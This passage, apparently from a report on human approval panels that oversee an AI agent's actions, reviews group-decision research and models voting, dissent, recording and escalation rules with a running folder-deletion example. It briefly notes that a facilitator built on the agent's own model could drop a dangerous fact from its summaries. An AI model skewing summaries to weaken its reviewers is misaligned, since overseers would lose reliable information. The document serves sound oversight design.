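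Paying members for good choices doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers paid members this way and gave them the same preferences, but groups still chose the worse option most of the time. More time may not help much either. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) found no clear difference in discussion length between the 23 groups that chose correctly and the 21 that didn't. Nicholson and colleagues report that telling members who knows about what has helped. An approval panel could do this by listing what each reviewer has checked.

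### Facts before verdicts

*The Psychologist* quotes Andreas Mojzisch as saying that 90% of group discussions start with members exchanging their preferences. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) tested the effect of this in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. They used a hidden profile, a problem that can be solved only by combining facts held by different members. They told some participants made-up preferences attributed to their fellow group members and told others nothing. Nicholson and colleagues report that 28% of those who were told preferences solved the problem, compared with 61% of those who were not. Knowing the preferences hurt performance even when one of them was for the right option, because people then paid less attention to the facts. In face-to-face groups, 40% of those that exchanged facts first found the answer, compared with 7% of those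 that exchanged preferences first.

Even so, most of the groups that started with facts failed. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals their own share of the facts and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up, but the participants still hardly ever found the answer. People seem to discount facts that go against what they already think. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged every fact.

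This complicates the case for the judge-first procedure in the previous section. Writing down a verdict early can help a reviewer resist a wrong AI recommendation, but it may also make the reviewer discount a colleague's facts. A panel could ask reviewers to write down facts, concerns and open questions before they see the recommendation, and to give a verdict only after reading each other's lists. This is a compromise between the findings of two sets of experiments, neither of which tested it. It makes most sense when reviewers know different things, because an early private verdict does less harm when they all have the same evidence.

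### When one person can convince the rest

A single member who is right is most likely to persuade the others when they can check the answer for themselves. Psychologists call the ideal case "truth wins", where one correct member is enough. On questions of judgment, groups more often go with the majority's answer ("majority wins"). *Group deliberation*, a set of course notes, describes an experiment in which people had to discover a rule about playing cards. Even on this checkable task, groups did only about as well as the second-best individuals.

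The notes also report a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, who had people answer questions alone and then in groups. When most members had started with the right answer, the group ended with it 79% of the time. When most had started with a wrong one, the group reached the right answer 44% of the time. Overall, groups were right on 66% of questions, and a majority vote without discussion would have been right on 62%. Those figures imply that out of 100 questions, discussion corrected a wrong majority on about 17 and led a right majority to a wrong answer on about 13.

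Discussion helps more if true objections persuade people more often than false ones. In the running example, a two-of-three rule approves 7.0 of the 20 harmful proposals, and in 5.8 of those cases one reviewer objected and was outvoted. Suppose discussion lets half of these lone objectors persuade a colleague, and that when two reviewers object, neither changes their mind. The number of harmful proposals approved then falls to 4.2.

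But a lone reviewer also objects to about 238 of the 980 harmless proposals. If only a tenth of these mistaken objectors persuade a colleague, wrongful refusals rise from 27 to 51. Counting each wrongful approval as 50 wrongful refusals, the weighted error total still falls from 379 to 259, below the 330 for unanimity without discussion. If mistaken objectors are as persuasive as correct ones, the total falls only to 355.

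The folder example favours discussion because once the three facts are shared, anyone can check whether another copy exists. When nobody can check the answer, a veto protects the panel better than persuasion does.

Discussion can also lead to worse decisions when members differ in ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments on visual judgments in which pairs of similar ability gained from deciding together, while unequal pairs did worse than their better member. A specialist on a panel shouldn't have to give a less able colleague's judgment equal weight.

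### Growing more confident together

After a discussion, group members often hold a stronger version of the view they started with, which psychologists call group polarization. One explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments, most of which support the side they already favour.

Polarization can be justified. Suppose there are seven reasons to approve an action and four to refuse it, all equally good. Each of three reviewers knows all four reasons to refuse but only five of the reasons to approve, so they lean slightly towards approval. Pooling what they know should make them more confident. If each had known only three of the reasons to approve, they would all have leaned towards refusal, and sharing all seven should have reversed their view.

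Discussion strengthened both right and wrong preferences among the students. In groups where every member had read all the facts, support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85%. In groups where the facts were split among members in a way that favoured a rival, support for the rival rose instead. In a third set of groups, the facts favoured one rival for half the members and the other rival for the rest, and support for the two rivals hardly changed, from 46% to 47% and from 33% to 36%.

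Most proposals are harmless, so reviewers will usually lean towards approval and become more confident in it after discussion. They will usually be right, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular approval is right. *Group deliberation* cites an experiment in which 98% of participants believed their group's judgments were in the more accurate half.

### Three structured procedures

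The simplest alternative to free discussion is estimate-talk-estimate:

1. Each member answers privately.
2. The group discusses the question.
3. Each member answers privately again, and the group counts only these final answers.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) uses a version of this procedure developed for people, in which members learn each other's first answers only if somebody mentions them. The private final vote lets a member keep an objection that the others didn't address, or drop one without embarrassment. It doesn't make anyone share more facts. The unassisted groups in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment followed the same three steps (first answers, discussion and a private final vote), and only 32.6% of them agreed on the best candidate.

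In the Delphi method, members don't meet. A coordinator collects anonymous answers with reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks for revised answers, usually for several rounds. The coordinator then combines the final answers. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. But if the summary shows how many people favour approval, members see the information that did harm in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments. A panel could avoid this by circulating only facts and questions in the first round. Several rounds also take time, so the method is a poor fit for urgent actions.

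In the nominal group technique, each member first writes a list silently and alone. The members then take turns reading out one item at a time until every item is on a common list. They discuss the items to clarify them, then privately vote on or rank the options. This suits the folder example well because the accountant has to contribute something before anyone argues for a decision.

For both methods, the evidence on hidden profiles comes from studies of their separate parts. Starting with facts helped in the experiments above. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which groups exchanged information better and made better decisions when they had to rank every option. In another study they cite, groups that made a specific plan to review the advantages of the options they didn't prefer did better than groups that only promised to do so. An approval panel's plan might be "before we approve,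 we read out every reason to refuse".

In Nicholson and colleagues' method, a group imagines that its decision has already gone badly wrong and works out why. In a hiring task, the method improved both information exchange and decisions.

Tausczik and Huang ran online hidden profile discussions among 4 to 32 people and found that people in medium-sized discussions did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. A three-person approval panel is smaller than any group in the study, so it may do better to consult someone else who knows the system than to assume it has all the facts.

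### AI facilitators

A facilitator manages a discussion without deciding the question. Alsobay and colleagues preregistered an experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting data, in which 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member's facts made the same wrong city look best. Some groups had no help, and others saw a single reminder to share what they knew. The rest had either a human facilitator or the language model GPT-4o, which posted in the chat every 90 seconds. Neither facilitator had facts about the cities.

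| Help | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by counting the pros and cons they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The groups with the facilitator made no better decisions, and the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance.

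The second column suggests why. Groups without help mentioned enough facts to identify the best city about twice as often as they chose it. They gave too much weight to facts about the city they favoured from the start. A panel may therefore gain more from listing every fact in a table and working through what each implies than from finding a few more facts.

Córdova and colleagues got a better result. The share of groups that agreed on the best candidate rose to 56.5%. Their facilitator could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, but it stepped in only when a language model rated one of these actions as likely to help. It worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or each member privately.

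Two features of the experiment make the improvement less impressive for an approval panel. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so no group began with all its members favoring the same wrong one. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely. Some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member when two were already right, which would not change the result under a two-of-three rule. Even with the shared facilitator, groups mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six separately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7 without help.

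An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 391 small groups in which a chatbot guided some people through private reflection before they met. This raised the rated quality of discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations, especially where members disagreed. The ratings measured how people deliberated, so they don't show that the groups would catch more harmful actions.

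### An AI that brings facts of its own

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, made the AI a member of the team. Students in 81 teams chose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job. Some teams had three people. Others added a chatbot that had all 40 facts about the applicants. The rest had two people and a chatbot that had only the facts the third person would have had. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts the chatbot had.

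Teams with the fully informed chatbot chose the best applicant 67.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for people alone and 28.6% for teams with the partly informed chatbot. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The fully informed chatbot recommended the best applicant, so teams could have succeeded just by following its advice. But 18 of the 22 teams that got its complete list of facts chose correctly, compared with one of the six that didn't. Teams decided whether to ask for the list, so more careful teams may have been more likely to get it.

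The partly informed chatbot is closer to what a panel should expect. Teams with this chatbot discussed more facts than teams without one, and brought up 58% of the separately held facts compared with 39%, but their decisions were no better. The chatbot recommended a wrong applicant, and teams accepted its advice about 41% of the time. They also questioned it more and trusted it less, which protected some of them from its advice but also made them less likely to use the facts that only it had.

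The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A current model would probably summarise its facts better, but its summary still couldn't include a fact that nobody had given it. For the folder, a system that searches the backup settings, the billing database and the folder's contents could show every reviewer all three facts, so spotting the danger would no longer depend on somebody remembering to mention them in a meeting. The panel would still need to know which records the system had searched.

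### A facilitator built on the agent's own model

None of these experiments tested a facilitator that runs on the same model as the agent whose action is under review. Whether it would bring the agent's blind spots into the discussion probably depends on its task. It can notice that the accountant hasn't spoken without understanding backups. To summarise the discussion, however, it has to choose which facts matter. If the agent proposed the deletion because its model treats a missing backup as unimportant, the facilitator could leave that fact out of the summary for the same reason.

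Summaries can easily lose a hidden danger. If a summary keeps each of the three facts about the folder 90% of the time, independently, it keeps all three 73% of the time. If it keeps each fact only 60% of the time, it keeps all three 22% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns of a related risk, that an AI mediator could unfairly silence minority views in public debates.

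A panel can let the agent's model handle turn-taking and use a different model, or a person, for summaries. Reviewers should also keep their own lists of facts next to any summary so they can see what it left out. A different model helps only if it overlooks different things from the agent's model. The organisation can test this with planted cases in which each reviewer gets one of three facts that are dangerous only in combination, counting how often the panel refuses the action with each facilitator and with none.

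## Dissent and what to do with it

A panel can discuss every fact its members know and still end with one reviewer against the rest. That reviewer may not voice the objection, or may voice it without anyone recording it or the reasons for it. The FDA adviser on Ariflo, for example, voiced a minority view but voted yes, so the official count shows no disagreement. Even a recorded objection has no force unless the panel's rules let it delay the action, block it or send it to someone else.

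### How disagreement helps a group

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether groups decide better when their members start out disagreeing. They had 135 groups of three choose among four applicants for a pilot's job. All 19 groups whose members had every fact chose the best applicant. The other groups faced a hidden profile, in which the best applicant looked weak at first. The researchers asked these participants for their private preferences, then used the answers to form the groups.

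| Members' first preferences | Groups | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed chose an applicant without exchanging any facts. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

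The benefit of disagreement when everyone is wrong is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Stasser and Titus found the opposite in 1985, when 12% of their divided groups and 24% of their like-minded groups chose the best candidate. The 62% may partly reflect ability, because someone who picks the right applicant despite misleading facts may be unusually good at the task.

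Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so when reviewers disagree, one side must be right. A reviewer can help even by objecting for the wrong reason. In the folder example, the storage engineer might be wrong to object that the deletion will slow the server, but the panel will spend longer on the folder and may learn about the invoices. A panel is likely to look least carefully when all its private votes are for approval, so it should read out its members' lists of facts even then.

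### Real and assigned dissenters

When nobody disagrees, a panel can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. The Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood and abolished it in 1983. It later invited a real critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) and describes two of her own experiments on whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

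In the first study, people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. The messages from the other three group members were scripted. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for a high sum, appearing either to believe it or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, with the same arguments in both cases. People who faced the seemingly sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own afterwards and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

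The second experiment used a management problem and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Only real dissent increased the number. A devil's advocate again used the same script as the real dissenter but had no significant effect, even when people knew the advocate believed the assigned position.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, so they don't show that real dissent leads to more correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that reading a dissenting message is different from arguing with the person who wrote it.

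Older research is more favorable to the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that the technique had also improved group performance compared with unchallenged expert advice. These results don't necessarily contradict Nemeth's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Some of the benefit may also come from the more orderly discussion the procedure imposes.

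Appointing a devil's advocate may work best when group members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups were less likely to stick with a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and they also had a devil's advocate. An advocate may therefore help least on panels whose members all agree, even though those panels seem to need one most.

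A panel should first look for someone who really has doubts. Private ratings of a proposal's risk will show who came closest to refusing, and the chair can ask that person what worried them. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the panel should not make this person the official devil's advocate, because colleagues may then treat a sincere concern as a performance.

It also helps to ask for dissent early. In *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, Mellody predicts that groups welcome dissent while a consensus is still moderate and prefer agreement once it is strong. An early objection can also encourage others to object. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is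 wrong.

### An AI as devil's advocate

A language model can play the critic without the social risk a group member would face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups. As in their earlier experiment, the groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but this time each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's. The members then discussed the case and voted again, and the majority decided.

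In most groups, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 joined the discussion and challenged either the AI's prediction or the view most members started with. Some versions posted three questions at the start and then stayed silent, while others replied to members throughout.

| Chatbot's target | Questions at the start only | Replies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction | No clear change in accuracy; slightly more reliance on the AI when it was right (*p* = 0.062) | Higher accuracy (*p* = 0.047) |
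| The group's majority | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The only significant gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. It barely reached significance, and with four versions tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, which is the effect an approval panel would most want.

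The chatbot also helped least with Black defendants with few earlier crimes, the group on which the AI was least accurate. The researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of the AI's training data, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of them, compared with 62.5% of the others. The chatbot was given the AI's predictions but no information about its training, so it could ask whether the AI was biased but couldn't show that it was. A devil's advocate for an approval panel would similarly need access to the agent's logs and the systems the agent would change.

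Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and their teammates' information lowest. A panel that judged its critic by members' satisfaction might therefore drop an effective one. Some of the irritation with the chatbot was deserved, though, because it sometimes repeated an argument until people ignored it.

If a chatbot on an approval panel argued against every proposal, reviewers would learn as little from its opposition as from the agent's constant support. Suppose that, in the running example, it talks a lone reviewer out of 10% of approvals, whether right or wrong. This stops 0.8 more harmful proposals but also blocks 88 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than 110 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, in which case the organisation should forbid the action anyway. If the chatbot instead finds facts that reviewers can check, and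 so changes 25% of wrong approvals and 5% of right ones, the threshold falls to about 22 times.

### Passing on a junior member's objection

An AI can also voice an objection that a person is afraid to raise. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also message the AI privately, and the AI reworded these messages and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know about this.

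| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors but made them feel worse. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group dismiss their ideas. They also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. When the AI made only its own arguments, juniors felt less alone in disagreeing.

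Only 12 juniors used each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved decisions. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported higher satisfaction with AI counterarguments in 12 groups. The two papers have such similar designs that they may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

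An AI that passes on an objection should attach evidence that doesn't depend on who is speaking. Senior people may ignore "Have we considered the risks?" from a chatbot, but "The nightly backup skips this folder", with a link to the backup settings, is harder to dismiss. The AI should also attach evidence to its own objections, since the lone dissenting adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment did little to help people spot a wrong majority.

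### What recording does to dissent

The US Federal Reserve provides the best-known evidence on how people behave once they know others will read what they said. Its Federal Open Market Committee, made up of governors in Washington and presidents of regional reserve banks, sets interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed the archives held full transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish these and the transcripts of future meetings after a five-year delay.

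Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the change to test whether publication discourages dissent. They found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew the transcripts would become public.

Governors' votes changed too. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards came from them. Publication can't fully explain this, because the presidents faced the same rule and kept dissenting. Calomiris attributes the change to members settling embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. An approval panel could do the same in a private chat before the official vote.

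Models of reputation in committees explain why members might hide disagreement. If competent people usually reach the right answer, they usually agree, so outsiders take a split vote as a sign that somebody is incompetent. In Visser and Swank's model, members therefore present a united front. In Levy's model, members who know how good they are do the opposite, because they can show their expertise by contradicting what people expect. Publication strengthens whichever motive a member has.

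Publication can also make people prepare better, because others will see how much they know. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts, using software to identify the topics of each speech. They compared newer members with more experienced ones, because newcomers have more reputation to build. After the change, newcomers used more figures and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare in advance. In the less scripted discussion of what to do, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

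Newcomers also began to have more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But influence over topics doesn't show that the newcomers were right, and meetings as a whole became less interactive.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used a statistical model of the committee's recommendations from 1970 to 2008. They estimate that openness made correct recommendations more likely overall, even though it reduced dissent. In their model, this is mainly because members hid their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Openness helped in recessions but did harm in booms, and it was better overall if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, which an approval panel can't assume. The model has to infer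 which recommendations were correct, so this is weaker evidence than a count of known mistakes.

### Names, anonymity and delay

None of these studies directly compares named, anonymous and delayed records. The Fed's transcripts name every speaker and come out after five years. Members still became more conformist, so delay alone doesn't remove the pressure to conform. Managers could probably read a panel's records much sooner.

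Anonymity has its own problems. Secrecy would remove the reason to prepare better. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that committee members hardly conformed for strategic reasons while they believed their meetings were secret, but Levy's model shows that concern for reputation can affect votes even in a secret committee. On a panel of three, colleagues can also often guess who raised an anonymous objection.

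People can still dissent when their names are attached to their votes. FDA committees became less unanimous after they switched to simultaneous voting, even though members' votes were public both before and after the switch. Because the votes were public throughout, the comparison doesn't show what effect naming has by itself.

The balance between preparation and conformity also depends on the voting rule. Suppose that a named record makes each reviewer in the running example prepare better and refuse 65% of harmful proposals instead of 60%. If all three must approve, the number of harmful proposals approved falls from 1.3 to 0.9, but the gain disappears if 9% of lone objectors give in during the discussion. Under a two-of-three rule, a lone objector can't block the action, so better preparation reduces the number from 7.0 to 5.6 no matter how many lone objectors give in.

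The Fed's newcomers improved in the part of the meeting they had prepared but conformed in the rest. This suggests a compromise, although none of these studies tested it. Each reviewer would write a named judgment before the discussion, and the system would lock it. The panel would then list the facts and questions raised in the discussion but not record who said what, so reviewers could think aloud without worrying about how a half-formed idea would look later.

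### Giving an objection force

A recorded objection can help the organisation learn, but it doesn't stop the action. A veto stops it, but vetoes also block many actions that should have been approved. A middle option is for an objection to send the case to a reviewer who has not yet taken part. How well this works depends on how much authority that reviewer has over the action.

The table compares several rules for a panel of three, using the running example and the same cost ratios *r* as before. All errors are independent, and the fresh reviewer has the same error rates as the others except in the last row.

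| Rule | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Cost if *r* = 5 | Cost if *r* = 50 | Cost if *r* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | 7.0 | 27 | 63 | 379 | 1,435 |
| Any objection blocks the action | 1.3 | 266 | 272 | 330 | 522 |
| After any objection, a fresh reviewer decides alone | 8.8 | 27 | 70 | 465 | 1,780 |
| After one objection, a fresh reviewer must also approve; two objections block | 3.6 | 51 | 69 | 230 | 768 |
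| The same, but the fresh reviewer checks the stated reason | 2.1 | 75 | 86 | 182 | 504 |

Letting the fresh reviewer decide alone lets through more harmful proposals than a single reviewer would have (8.0), because the fresh reviewer can approve a proposal that all three members refused.

Counting the newcomer's vote together with the others works much better. A proposal with one objection then needs a third approval, and a proposal with two objections fails. This gives the same results as requiring three approvals from a panel of four, but the newcomer reads only about 244 of the 1,000 proposals. This rule is better than a plain veto unless a wrongful approval is more than about 93 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

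Telling the fresh reviewer why the objector objected can help further, because it turns a general review into a specific check. The last row uses invented figures and assumes that the reviewer then refuses 85% of the disputed harmful proposals but also 20% of the disputed harmless ones. Under these assumptions, a plain veto is better only above a ratio of about 220.

Disputed cases may also be harder than average. If the fresh reviewer catches only 45% of the harmful ones, 4.4 get through instead of 3.6. The fresh reviewer should therefore work from different evidence if possible. They should see the objection but not the vote count, since two approvals could look like a reason to dismiss the objection. The person who wants the action must not choose the fresh reviewer.

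Escalation also takes time. Under the last two rules, about 238 harmless proposals have to wait for another opinion. If each wait does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful refusal, this adds about 24 to the total harm. At *r* = 200, the total for the last rule is then 528, slightly more than for the veto. If nobody is available to review the objection, the action should stay blocked until someone is, because otherwise a user can get past an objection by waiting.

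### A sample decision record

Suppose the accountant in the folder example votes to refuse the deletion. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Delete the folder "archive-2023" to free disk space |
| Private vote, locked before discussion | Refuse |
| Confidence | 15% chance that the deletion does serious harm |
| Reason | The folder holds copies of the 2023 invoices, and nobody has confirmed that the originals still exist |
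| Evidence that would change the vote | A database search that finds the originals, or a backup that somebody has successfully restored |
| Final vote | Refuse |
| Panel's decision | Two approved and one refused, so the case went to a fresh reviewer, who refused |
| Outcome | A search found no originals, so the deletion would have destroyed the only copies |

Reviewers enter the probability of harm in the confidence field because "How sure are you of your vote?" is ambiguous. A reviewer can think that an action is probably safe and still be right to refuse it. If a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, any chance of harm above 2% justifies a refusal. A reviewer who writes 10% and votes to approve has either misunderstood the stakes or given in to the other reviewers.

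The reason matters because votes can reflect temperament as well as evidence. *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) found that emotional tone in the Fed's transcripts strongly predicted who dissented but had little effect on the policies members favoured. The field for evidence that would change the vote shows the panel what to check to settle the disagreement, which here takes one database search.

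Recording the private and final votes separately shows who changed their mind. If reviewers often drop objections without getting the evidence they asked for, the panel probably has a conformity problem.

### Scoring reviewers and their objections

Once outcomes are known, an organisation can compare them with the probabilities reviewers wrote down. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm) across all cases. Lower scores are better.

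This score is hard to use when harms are rare. In the running example, someone who writes 2% for every proposal without reading it scores 0.0196. A typical reviewer who correctly writes 11% after noticing a warning sign and 0.9% otherwise scores 0.0186, hardly better. Planted cases distinguish the two easily, because the typical reviewer refuses 60% of the harmful ones and the one who doesn't read them refuses none. The planted set should also include harmless proposals that look alarming, or people who refuse everything will score well.

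Refused proposals also have no real outcomes, since those actions never ran. An organisation therefore can't check a successful objection against what happened, as it can with an overruled one. It can partly fill this gap by running a random sample of refused proposals on a copy of the system, or by asking an investigator to work out what would have happened.

Judging objectors by how often they are right would be a mistake, because even objections that are usually wrong can help the panel identify riskier proposals. In the running example, a proposal that goes ahead over one objection is about 13 times as likely to be harmful as one that all three reviewers approved. The overruled objector is still nearly always wrong, since the odds of harm after two approvals and one refusal are only 1 to 41. Comparing the two harm rates shows how useful dissent is to the panel, but estimating them well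 takes several thousand proposals because so few are harmful.

Scores can also bring back the pressure to conform, especially for new reviewers still building a reputation. An organisation could keep each member's planted-case results private, and calculate the value of overruled objections only for the panel as a whole. Nobody would then need to stay quiet to avoid a personal record of false alarms.
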